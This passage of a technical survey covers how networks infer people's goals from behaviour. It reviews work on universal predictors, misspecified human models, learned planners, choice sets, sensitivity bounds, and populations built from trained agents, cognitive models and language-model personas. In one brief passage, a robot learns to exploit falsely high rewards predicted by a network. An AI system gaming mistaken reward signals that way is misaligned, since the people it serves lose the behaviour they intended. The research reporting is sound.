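If the problem is a designer's narrow choice of agents, a much broader population might seem to solve it. The broadest population anyone can simulate is the set of all computable programs, which includes programs that imitate every kind of agent a computer can imitate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on an approximation of this population, aiming to amortise Solomonoff induction. In its ideal form, Solomonoff induction predicts the output of any N-bit program perfectly after fewer than N errors.

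The training data came from random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. The networks learned to predict the next symbol. Larger networks did better, and all of them beat a rough bound calculated from the programs, which the networks never saw. Transformers trained on this data were also slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

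Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such a population may give little weight to tasks that matter to humans. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but it is extremely unlikely to. They prove that a designer can change the weights of the programs without losing universality, provided that every program keeps some chance of being drawn and the weights meet some mild technical conditions. In their experiments, reweighting made "interesting" programs 137 times as common. The proof also shows that reweighting is equivalent to switching to another universal machine, so the designer's preferences still enter through the choice of language.

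*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that the network in this experiment learns by ordinary optimisation and that the structure comes from the process that generates the programs.

A broad population does not guarantee good forecasts for unusual agents either. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) analyses a network whose average loss over the population is η bits above the ideal predictor's. For a source with prior weight w, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of the order of log(1/w), but the network's can be larger by an amount of the order of η/w. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the network's error can be around 10,000 instead of around 20, ignoring constant factors. Averaged over the population, the extra error is only of the order of 0.01, so a designer who looked only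 at the average would not notice the problem.

A perfect universal predictor would still have no goal head. Its training data are strings of symbols, which do not show which parts of the programs behind them are goals and which are mistakes. To train a goal head, a designer would have to add a rule for reading a reward function off each program. The designer could restrict the population to programs that consist of a planner and a reward function, make shorter programs more likely, and use the reward functions as labels. But this would bring back the simplicity prior. The indifferent planner, which has no goal, would then be among the most common explanations of any behaviour unless the designer excluded it by hand.

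## What happens when the assumed agents differ from the observed one

The person a network observes may make errors that no agent in its simulated population makes. Researchers call this *misspecification*, and Bayesian inference does not detect it. The posterior divides all the probability among the agents that the model allows, so unfamiliar errors are attributed to familiar goals, beliefs and errors. The best-fitting explanation is often a goal the person doesn't have.

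### Growing confidence in a false goal

Suppose a walker likes both cafés equally but follows whichever colleague leaves the office first, and ends up at the far café on 18 days out of 30. The observer's model includes only two walkers, both Boltzmann-rational and equally likely at the outset, and neither follows colleagues. One has no preference and goes to the far café 12% of the time, while the other prefers it and goes there 88% of the time. Each day at the far café multiplies the odds of a preference by 7.4, and each day at the near one divides them by the same factor. With six more far days than near ones, the odds that the walker prefers the far café reach about 160,000 to 1.

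Yet a walker with this preference would go to the far café on about 26 of the 30 days, and would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of going on 18 or fewer. The posterior hides this because it compares the candidates only with each other. More data makes the problem worse. If p is the walker's real behaviour, p₁ the behaviour of the candidate with the preference and p₂ that of the one without, then after n days the log odds in favour of the preference are on average

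n [KL(p ‖ p₂) − KL(p ‖ p₁)]

If one of the two candidates is closer to the truth, the observer becomes more and more certain of it, even if it is far from the truth. A goal head trained on these two kinds of walker would learn to give the same answer.

A single movement can also mislead a network. If an ordinary robot arm reached straight for its goal, an ideal network trained on the mirror-image arms of Schwarzer and colleagues would place the goal on the opposite side. The movement would look like many in the training data.

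These mistakes are at least predictable, because an exact Bayesian observer who assumed the same population of agents would make them too. Mistakes about behaviour that no simulated agent would produce are not predictable in this way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, the rewards their method infers converge to the average reward under the posterior as the data grows, but the proof covers roughly only trajectories that the simulated agents could produce.

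When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnets on a species of random agent they had not been trained on, the errors closely followed Bayes' rule, but every one of those species could produce any sequence of moves. Boltzmann noise also gives every path a nonzero probability, but a path with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never occur in training.

Gaps in the training data can also affect the reported rewards. In the experiments by Schwarzer and colleagues, a network predicted the reward of each state the robot might reach. When the labelled states did not cover every region the robot later explored, the network sometimes predicted falsely high rewards in some states, and the robot learned to exploit them.

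### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

If a wrong assumption about the planner leads to false goal inferences, one remedy is to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Unlike a ToMnet, their network is a learned planner that takes in a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. Inferring a reward therefore requires a search rather than a single pass. The program starts from a guess and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's policy matches the observed one. The choice of training agents still matters, for the same reason as in a ToMnet.

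The agents live in random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven squares that carry a positive or negative reward. Their moves sometimes slip sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of planner:

- The *optimal* agent plans perfectly.
- The *naive* agent overvalues immediate reward and doesn't foresee that it will give in to temptation.
- The *sophisticated* agent overvalues immediate reward too, but foresees this and takes detours around temptations.
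- The *myopic* agent looks only a few steps ahead.
- The *overconfident* agent underestimates the chance of slipping.
- The *underconfident* agent overestimates it.

Each kind of demonstrator also has a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve kinds. The program received 8,000 demonstrations from each kind, and each demonstration was a complete policy for one gridworld.

The methods differ in how they obtain the planner. In the paper's full results, the columns "Optimal" and "Boltzmann" stand for networks trained to imitate simulated agents of those two kinds, whatever the demonstrator was like. "Algorithm 1" trains the network on 7,000 of the demonstrator's own policies with the true rewards, then infers the rewards for the other 1,000. "Joint w/ init", which receives no true rewards, first trains on 7,000 policies of simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards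 together to fit the demonstrator. "VI" replaces the network with soft value iteration, a nearly exact planner for an optimal agent.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally for the reward it inferred, then measuring how much true reward the plan earned as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | "Optimal" | "Boltzmann" | "Algorithm 1" | "Joint w/ init" | "VI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
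| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Assuming that a Boltzmann demonstrator was optimal earned 8.5% of the possible reward, whereas learning its planner from tasks with known rewards earned 91.4%. The nearly exact planner did no better with the same wrong assumption, so the network did not cause the low reward.

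*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) provides names for the two kinds of error here. *Behavioural* misspecification means that the assumed decision model did not generate the observed policy. *Statistical* misspecification means that the network or other function cannot represent the right answer. For the optimal demonstrator, the statistical error from replacing the nearly exact planner with the network of Algorithm 1 caused a loss of 11 percentage points. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, the behavioural error caused a loss of more than 80 points.

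Shah and colleagues are more pessimistic about learning the planner. They conclude that it helps, but that the benefit is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network as a planner, a loss they measured on the optimal demonstrator. Their full results are more mixed. On the six demonstrators without noise, the nearly exact planner averaged 96% and Algorithm 1 averaged 87%, but on the six with noise, the nearly exact planner averaged 48% and Algorithm 1 averaged 92%.

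Assuming optimality did little harm when the demonstrator had only a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an observer who assumes optimality can still identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and going there and staying earns nearly the maximum reward. The test is therefore lenient towards such biases. An assistant that has to know how much someone likes their second and third choices would need more information than the location of the best square.

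The most informative results are for the optimal demonstrator, for which Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed. In the next table, "Coord w/ init" and "Coord w/o init" alternate between training the planner and training the rewards, instead of training both together. Methods marked "w/o init" skip the initial training on simulated optimal agents.

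| Column in the full results | Possible reward earned (%) | Moves predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "VI" | 98.1 | 25.7 |
| "Joint w/ init" | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| "Optimal" | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| "Algorithm 1" | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| "Coord w/ init" | 86.2 | 62.8 |
| "Boltzmann" | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| "Joint w/o init" | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| "Coord w/o init" | −4.2 | 63.0 |

(The paper's running text gives 86.2% for "Algorithm 2", its name for joint training with the initial phase. That figure matches the column for training in turns. The joint version scored 88.5%.)

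Joint training that began with simulated optimal agents achieved 88.5% of the possible reward. Without those agents, it achieved 2.6% but predicted moves better than the other seven methods. The method that was best at inferring rewards had the lowest accuracy in predicting moves, though high accuracy is difficult for any method because several moves are often equally good.

Joint training without the simulated agents could settle on any planner and reward that together fitted the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem shows that some of these pairs are always useless. It earned 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, which suggests that planning for the inferred rewards produced much the same behaviour regardless of the demonstrator observed. The initial phase made the rewards usable by supplying, through simulated agents, the assumption that people are roughly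 rational. The assumption did not have to be exact. Joint training after that phase averaged 86.4% across the twelve demonstrators, while a network that kept the planner fixed after the same phase averaged 67.0%.

Later work has removed most of the loss that Shah and colleagues attributed to neural planners. On the same benchmark, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network to map a policy directly to a reward, without a planner. It came close to the maximum and matched or exceeded Algorithm 1 for all twelve demonstrators. They trained it on 5,000 examples of policies with known rewards and validated it on 2,000.

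In the robot-arm tasks, the same approach also worked on gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go without picking the object up. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards, while three methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume it is competent scored zero or less. In all of these results, the network had learned from examples of the kind of behaviour it later had to interpret, so they don't show how badly it does when the training agents differ from the observed one.

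### Worse than making no inference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of a wrong planner without any neural network. They used exact Bayesian inference on small simulated problems, so every loss came from the observer's assumptions or from the behaviour itself. They generated the biases by altering the equation that a rational planner solves:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

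Here V(s) is the value of a situation s, P gives the probabilities of what happens next, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. Lowering γ produces a myopic agent. Raising each probability to a power n and rescaling produces an agent with an illusion of control, which at large n acts as if the most likely outcome were certain. Other changes produce agents that are optimistic, averse to losses or interested only in the most intense moment of an experience.

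An observer with the correct model of the agent can't do worse on average than one who ignores the behaviour. The correct observer's average log loss is

H(θ) − I(θ; ξ)

where θ is the reward, ξ is the observed trajectory, H is the uncertainty before seeing it and I, the mutual information, is never negative. With a wrong model, this guarantee disappears. In one set of problems there were 64 possible reward functions. If all are equally likely, ignoring the behaviour costs 6 bits, but an observer who becomes so convinced of a wrong reward that the true one is left with a probability of one in 1,000 loses 10 bits.

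Chan and colleagues found that interpreting systematically biased agents as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could be worse than keeping the prior. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a reward at the bottom of a small grid and another at the top. A myopic agent goes to the bottom because it plans too few steps ahead to take the top reward into account. A Boltzmann-rational agent would go there only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so the observer infers that the bottom reward is not much smaller.

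An observer that correctly assumed the agent was myopic, but had the wrong degree of myopia, usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong sort of myopia helped, for example a low discount factor when the agent really planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. This suggests that when designing a simulated population, including a bias matters more than getting its strength exactly right.

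Chan and colleagues found that a bias can make behaviour more informative about an agent's reward function. In a driving simulation, they gave the driver one of four reward functions and had it plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The observer knew the planning horizon and started with 1.39 nats (2 bits) of uncertainty about the reward function. Watching the driver with the shortest horizon reduced this by 0.70 nats, while watching the one with the longest horizon reduced it by only 0.004 nats. The more far-sighted driver merged between two cars whatever its reward function was. The short-sighted drivers also merged unless they cared enough about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. An observer who treated the short-sighted behaviour as random error would lose this information.

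### Options the person never considered

An observer also needs to know what the person could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a larger, cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

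The mistake comes from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r_θ(c)) / Σ exp(β r_θ(c′))

where r_θ(c) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over all options c′ in the *choice set* C. If C contains only the flashy packet, the shopper buys it with probability 1 whatever they like, and the purchase is no evidence of anything. If C contains both packets, the same purchase counts as evidence of a liking for flashy packaging.

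Freedman and colleagues tested this in four gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated human picked the best path from one set of paths, and a robot inferred the human's reward on the assumption that the choice came from another set. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. The median regret was zero for every type of mismatch, so most of these errors did not affect the robot's behaviour. The averages were very different:

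| What the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Fewer options than the human had, including the best one | 0.04 |
| Extra options, when the human already had the best one | −0.04 |
| Extra options, including a best one that the human lacked | 0.23 |
| A best option that the human lacked, while leaving out some that the human had | 2.06 |

Regret is negative in the second row because the robot did slightly better with the wrong set than with the right one. The first two rows have equal and opposite values because swapping the two sets turns one case into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero whenever each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the human would make the same choice from either.

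In the last row, the worst-case regret was 24.7. A human whose only options are bad paths may pick one that crosses a lot of lava because the alternative crosses even more. If the robot assumes the alternatives were all shorter and crossed less lava, the human seems to have chosen the worst path, and the robot infers that the human likes long paths through lava.

A realistic bias produced a similar error. A simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal square, although a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected that path, and its regret was 0.67.

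Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming too many options, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. Many simulated populations already do this, since their agents know the whole map. But a network trained on such agents interprets every shortcut the observed agent didn't notice as one it rejected. The campus simulator of Doering and colleagues is a partial exception, because its agents never consider places they believe are closed.

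### How much harm a small mistake can do

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that we will never have a completely accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains. They ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough. If it is, better models will steadily improve the inferred rewards. If a slight error can produce a completely wrong reward, improving the model may not help until it is perfect.

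*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two contrasting results. In both, the observer picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most likely, and the human model's error is the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model for every reward and in every situation, yet the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error in θ of more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct this demonstrator by starting from the assumed model and greatly raising the probability of actions in a tiny interval around each observed one, but only for the true reward. The intervals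 are so narrow that the overall behaviour barely changes, but they contain all the data, and the observer attributes the data to a different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the bias has to occur at exactly the actions the observer records.

The positive result is a bound on the average squared error:

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s [KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ* is the true parameter, θ̃ is the inferred parameter, π* is the real behaviour, and π̃ is the assumed behaviour. The right side averages over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The result depends on two conditions.

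The first assumption is that exactly one θ fits the data best under the demonstrator's real behaviour. Hong and colleagues admit that this is strong, but they make it to separate the effects of a wrong model from the ambiguity that exists even with the right one.

The second is *strong log-concavity*. For every action, a graph of its log probability against θ has to curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises therefore can't become more likely again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition. Moving up is the best choice if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

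The size of c also matters. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and two options whose values differ by θ, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If θ can be at most 2 in either direction, c is 0.105 and the squared error is at most 19 times the model's error. If θ can be as large as 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the factor rises to about 300. An agent with such a strong preference chooses the worse option only about once in 150 choices, so a small change in that rate corresponds to a large change in the inferred reward.

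Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases. If the agent's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the error of the model is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This too is linear in the mistake, but the constant can be enormous. With five actions, rewards of at most 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is about 670 nats per decision, which rules out almost nothing.

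Their experiments are therefore better evidence than these formulas. In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the error in the inferred reward rose smoothly with the error in the model. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When they gradually replaced the assumption of near-optimal play with a model trained on these recordings, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. But in each experiment the observer had to infer only one number and was given the rest of the reward.

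*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), also by Skalse and Abate, is much less optimistic. It criticises the two conditions and the use of squared distance. Doubling every reward moves θ a long way without changing how policies are ranked, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores differences, such as scale, that never affect the ranking of policies. Two reward functions have distance 0 if they rank all policies the same way.

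A wrong β only rescales the reward, so it does not affect this measure. But no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the model predicts. For example, a walker with β = 1 who values the far café 0.01 units more than the near one, all costs included, chooses it 50.25% of the time. A walker with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their policies differ by only half a percentage point, but their reward functions are as far apart as possible.

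How serious such a reversal is depends on how much the walker cares about the choice. If an assistant books the wrong café, a nearly indifferent walker loses little, whereas one who cares a great deal but chooses almost at random loses a lot. The observer can't distinguish these two walkers because they behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, which they regard as very large. The cause is the state-dependent potential Φ, whose bonuses normally cancel out. If the agent discounts by γ₁, adding γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ has no effect on its behaviour. For an agent that discounts by γ₂, the bonuses no longer cancel, and each arrival in s′ leaves a remainder of

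(γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

If the discount factors are 0.990 and 0.989 and Φ is 10,000 in some state, the remainder is 10 units per visit, which could outweigh the rest of the agent's reward. A smaller difference between the discount factors has the same effect if Φ is larger. A similar argument shows that even a small error about how actions lead from one state to another can have a large effect on what the observer infers.

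These are worst cases, so they don't contradict the results of Chan and colleagues, whose observers did well with the wrong discount factor. Those observers had only a few dozen candidate rewards, none of which contained a huge potential. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more recent theoretical result that is also milder. It considers an expert whose behaviour exactly fits a reward close to the true one, such as someone slightly mistaken about the task. The expert's loss of true reward then grows with the square of the difference between the two rewards, so halving the difference cuts the loss to a quarter. When the inferred reward is used in a new environment, the mistake adds no more than this loss. But the result applies only if the whole error is equivalent to a small change in the reward, which isn't true of a commuter who takes the worse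 route every day.

The effect of errors like the commuter's depends on which action the person takes most often. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a theorem by Skalse and Abate showing that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality finds the right optimal policies only if the agent takes optimal actions most frequently. Someone who takes the best route on 60% of days and wanders on the others meets this condition, but someone with a firm habit of taking a slower route does not, even if that route adds only a minute a day.

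Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the worst cases. A simulated population does this automatically. The ToMnet's goal-seeking agents have four positive rewards that add up to 1, which rules out a bonus of 10,000. But Skalse and Abate point out that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. If a goal head can represent only preferences for cafés' food, it will report that a walker prefers the food at the far café even when the walker goes there for the exercise.

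## Populations made from trained agents, human data and language models

A designer who writes simulated agents by hand can give them only the goals, beliefs and mistakes that come to mind. Some researchers therefore train agents by trial and error, fit them to records of human behaviour or ask language models to act as people. These agents can behave in ways the designer did not expect, but the designer still has to decide what to reward, whom to imitate and which parts of the behaviour to label as goals.

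### Agents trained by trial and error

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained some of the ToMnet's agents by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The mazes contained the usual four objects and a subgoal. An agent earned 1 for reaching the subgoal and 1 for consuming its preferred object, and it lost 0.005 with every move. Consuming any of the four objects ended the episode, and the other three earned nothing, so the best plan was to visit the subgoal first and then the preferred object.

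There were three kinds of agent:

- *Blind* agents could not see the maze. They received only their last action and reward, which they could remember and combine over time.
- *Memoryless* agents saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves and based each move only on what was in view.
- *Memory-equipped* agents saw the same window and could remember what they had seen.

Each of the three kinds consisted of ten trained networks in four versions, one for each preferred object, so the ToMnet learned from 120 agents. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on another 120 agents, trained from different random initial weights.

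The ToMnet received four past episodes of an agent's behaviour, without a label for the agent's type. For the same maze, it predicted that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall and then turn, that a memoryless agent would take objects as it came across them, and that an agent with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal. Past episodes were especially useful for predicting which object a test agent would consume. The character net, which summarises them, cut the loss for this prediction from 0.36 to 0.16. Adding the mental state net, which follows the current episode, reduced it only to 0.14. The two nets together predicted the next move clearly better than either did alone.

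Training also produced habits that nobody had specified. The clockwise and anticlockwise groups of memoryless agents in the ToMnet's embedding were following the wall on one side, a classic way to explore a maze without memory. Some used the right-hand rule and others the left. The reward function favours neither side, so each agent must have developed its habit during its own training. The ToMnet learned to predict these habits in agents it had never encountered.

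### The false-belief tests

Agents that see only part of a maze can be wrong about the rest. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this to build a gridworld version of the Sally–Anne test, in which psychologists ask a child where Sally will look for a toy that Anne moved while Sally was out of the room. In the gridworld version, whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four other objects would instantly swap places.

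In the gridworld, an agent that prefers the blue object sees it, walks away from it to the subgoal and then decides whether to turn back. If the blue object was at most two squares away, the agent can see whether it is still there, and a swap makes the agent much less likely to turn back. If the object was further away, the agent can't see the swap, so the swap doesn't affect its next move.

The ToMnet's input included the whole maze and every swap, so it had to ignore information that the agent didn't have. It did this for unfamiliar agents, although it predicted that swaps beyond the edge of their view would still affect them a little. When the population included agents with views from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 squares, the ToMnet also inferred from past episodes how far each agent could see, and therefore which swaps the agent would miss.

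Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained a ToMnet on episodes without swaps. When they tested it on swaps, its predictions were qualitatively the same. The formula for the ideal forecast doesn't cover this test, because swaps had zero probability in the ToMnet's training, so the result depended on how the network generalised. It had presumably learned what an agent's moves depend on, such as the objects the agent can see and where it saw objects earlier. That would be enough to predict what the agent does when a distant object moves.

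This is the strongest evidence that a network can learn more from a simulated population than the population's designer wrote into it. However, the agents had experienced swaps in their own training, so the test doesn't show whether the ToMnet would have done as well with agents that had never encountered one.

### Choices behind the trained agents

The designers still chose much about the agents, including their rewards, how far they could see and whether they had a memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues also selected for competence by training 33 networks for each combination of settings and keeping the 20 that earned the most reward. The ToMnet's population therefore excluded the 13 least successful networks, and a person who navigated as badly as they did would be unlike any agent in it.

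Rabinowitz and colleagues made the four versions of each network by swapping its inputs. For example, they turned an agent that preferred blue into one that preferred pink by swapping the inputs that showed it where the blue and pink objects were. Nothing else about the agent changed, so every habit occurs equally often with every favourite object. Goals and habits are therefore exactly independent in this population, as they are when a designer draws them separately.

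Other errors came from the training process. Agents with wide views were often slow to react when their preferred object suddenly appeared beside them. Rabinowitz and colleagues speculate that these agents had time to take in the change over several steps, whereas an agent with a 3-by-3 view might lose sight of the object after a single move. Although nobody deliberately built this error into the agents, there is no particular reason to expect people to make it.

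The experiments did not train a goal head, but the simulator could supply labels for one. It records each agent's preferred object, meaning the one that earned a reward in training. This label fits the memoryless agents poorly, because they took whatever they came across. If such an agent had been rewarded for the blue object, a goal head trained on these records would learn to report that it wants the blue object and takes the others by mistake. Another designer could label the agent's goal as any object within reach and count the same behaviour as success.

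Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report the true location of every object, and used these reports as the belief labels. A "belief" in this population is therefore a network's best guess at where the objects are, and a misconception that affected only an agent's moves would not appear in the labels.

### Simulators fitted to people

Agents trained by trial and error pick up the habits of small neural networks. Giving them human habits requires data about people, which are expensive to collect. To work with limited human data, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) trained a network first on simulated choices and then on human ones in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*.

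The choices were between gambles. For example, most people prefer nothing for certain to an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both are worth the same on average. The simulated data came from BEAST, a cognitive model (a program that psychologists write to reproduce human choices). BEAST estimates each gamble's average payoff and adds the effects of four human tendencies: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, caring whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and trying to avoid immediate regret.

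Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to generate choice frequencies for about 100,000 pairs of gambles, trained a network to reproduce them and then fine-tuned it on human choices. They tested it on data from a 2015 competition, which covered only 90 pairs. The mean squared error in the predicted share of people choosing a gamble was 0.0739 for a network trained only on the human data, 0.0099 for BEAST and 0.0053 for the network trained on BEAST's output and then on the human data.

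They then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human choices on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training problems, or about 100, the error was 0.016 for the network pretrained on BEAST and 0.039 for one without pretraining. With all the training problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so this much human data had almost completely replaced the assumptions that came from the simulator.

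This worked because the human data contained what the network had to predict. But the data had no labels for goals, so fine-tuning on them could not show whether avoiding regret is an error or something that people want.

Accuracy on gambles may not carry over to other decisions either. Ho and Griffiths point out that machine-learning models trained in one domain can have difficulty in a related one, and they suggest looking for more general principles. One candidate is that people do the best they can with limited memory, attention and time.

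Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2022), in *Differentiable User Models*, built populations on this principle. One of their cognitive models simulates the eye movements of someone looking for an item in a drop-down menu, with limits on what the person can perceive. Fitting this model to a user's behaviour had taken at least 700 hours of processor time. Hämäläinen and colleagues instead meta-trained a network on about 1,000 simulated users so it could adapt to a new user during the interaction.

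They think models of users are very likely to be misspecified. Their remedy is to add recorded behaviour from real users to the simulated data and retrain the network. This helps the network predict actions, as fine-tuning on human gambles does. The network summarises each user as a list of numbers with no labels for goals or errors, like a ToMnet's character embedding.

*CogFormer* (2026) describes a network that reports named quantities, the parameters of many related cognitive models, without retraining for each model. It learns from simulated pairs of parameters and behaviour, so its labels are the parameter values that the simulator used. A user must decide whether to believe the cognitive model before concluding that a real person has such a parameter.

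### Language models as simulated people

Language models learn from text by a vast number of people, so they might provide a realistic population without requiring a cognitive model. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking five models to predict which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 of the choices13k problems.

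When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. For people's actual choices, that correlation was 0.48. When the model was asked to take the participant's place and choose for itself, it was 0.90. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model's predictions were much less rational, but they also matched people's choices less well, with a correlation of 0.48 instead of 0.61. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, and these predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

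A second experiment tested goal inference directly. The language models read descriptions of 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet instead of two others together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was offered. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.95 with that of a model that assumes people are roughly rational, and at 0.97 with that of human participants. The human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the rational model's.

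People interpret others' choices as rational even though their own often aren't. This makes it hard to notice when a network assumes too much rationality. If a designer checks the network's goal reports against human judgements, the network may score very well because the judges make the same assumption.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later results are more complicated. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models a large set of experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. In tasks about beliefs, they frequently gave rational answers. A population of such models might have realistic attitudes to risk but draw better conclusions from evidence than people do. A network trained on that population would have few examples of reasoning errors to learn from, and could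 wrongly attribute a real person's error to an unusual preference.

Giving a language model information about a particular person only slightly improves its predictions of that person's answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's own in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy, measured as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 0.748. Accuracy was 0.746 when the model was given only a person's demographic details, 0.734 when it was given no information about them, and 0.629 for random answers.

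The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 for demographic details alone. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and Peng and colleagues list "hyper-rationality" among five systematic distortions. Both are problems for meta-training, since a network can learn to allow for differences between people only if its training population contains them.

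### Consistent personas

Personalisation is one of the main uses of such populations. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to infer a user's preferences from a few choices between pairs of responses. This is meta-training with a different user in each example. For general questions, the training users came from 1,500 personas written by a language model, with various ages, genders and locations. A language model also chose the response each persona would prefer.

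These choices were often inconsistent at first. A persona whose description did not mention diet might prefer vegan cake recipes in one example and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o revise the descriptions. If a description gave no basis for a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added information to the description so that later choices would agree with it. They also showed each pair of responses in both orders and discarded the pair if the preference changed.

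The revisions reduced the average entropy of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. For a choice between two responses, that is like going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Singh and colleagues consider this consistency crucial because meta-training needs structure that carries over from one user to the next. But real people can like both vegan cake and steakhouses, and they sometimes change their minds for no reason. In this population, nearly every choice expresses a stable preference, and some of those preferences began as random picks.

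One version of the network first writes a description of the user. Training favours descriptions close to the persona's original text, so that text serves as the goal label. The network would probably describe a person's passing whim as part of who they are.

The method did work with real users. Fifty people chose between responses to 11 questions. They preferred the personalised response to the original model's 68% of the time, and to that of a model trained on the same data without personalisation 72% of the time. With simulated users as judges, the win rate over the original model was 83%. People could prefer the personalised responses even if the network had not separated their goals from their mistakes.

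### Simulated and real users in conversation

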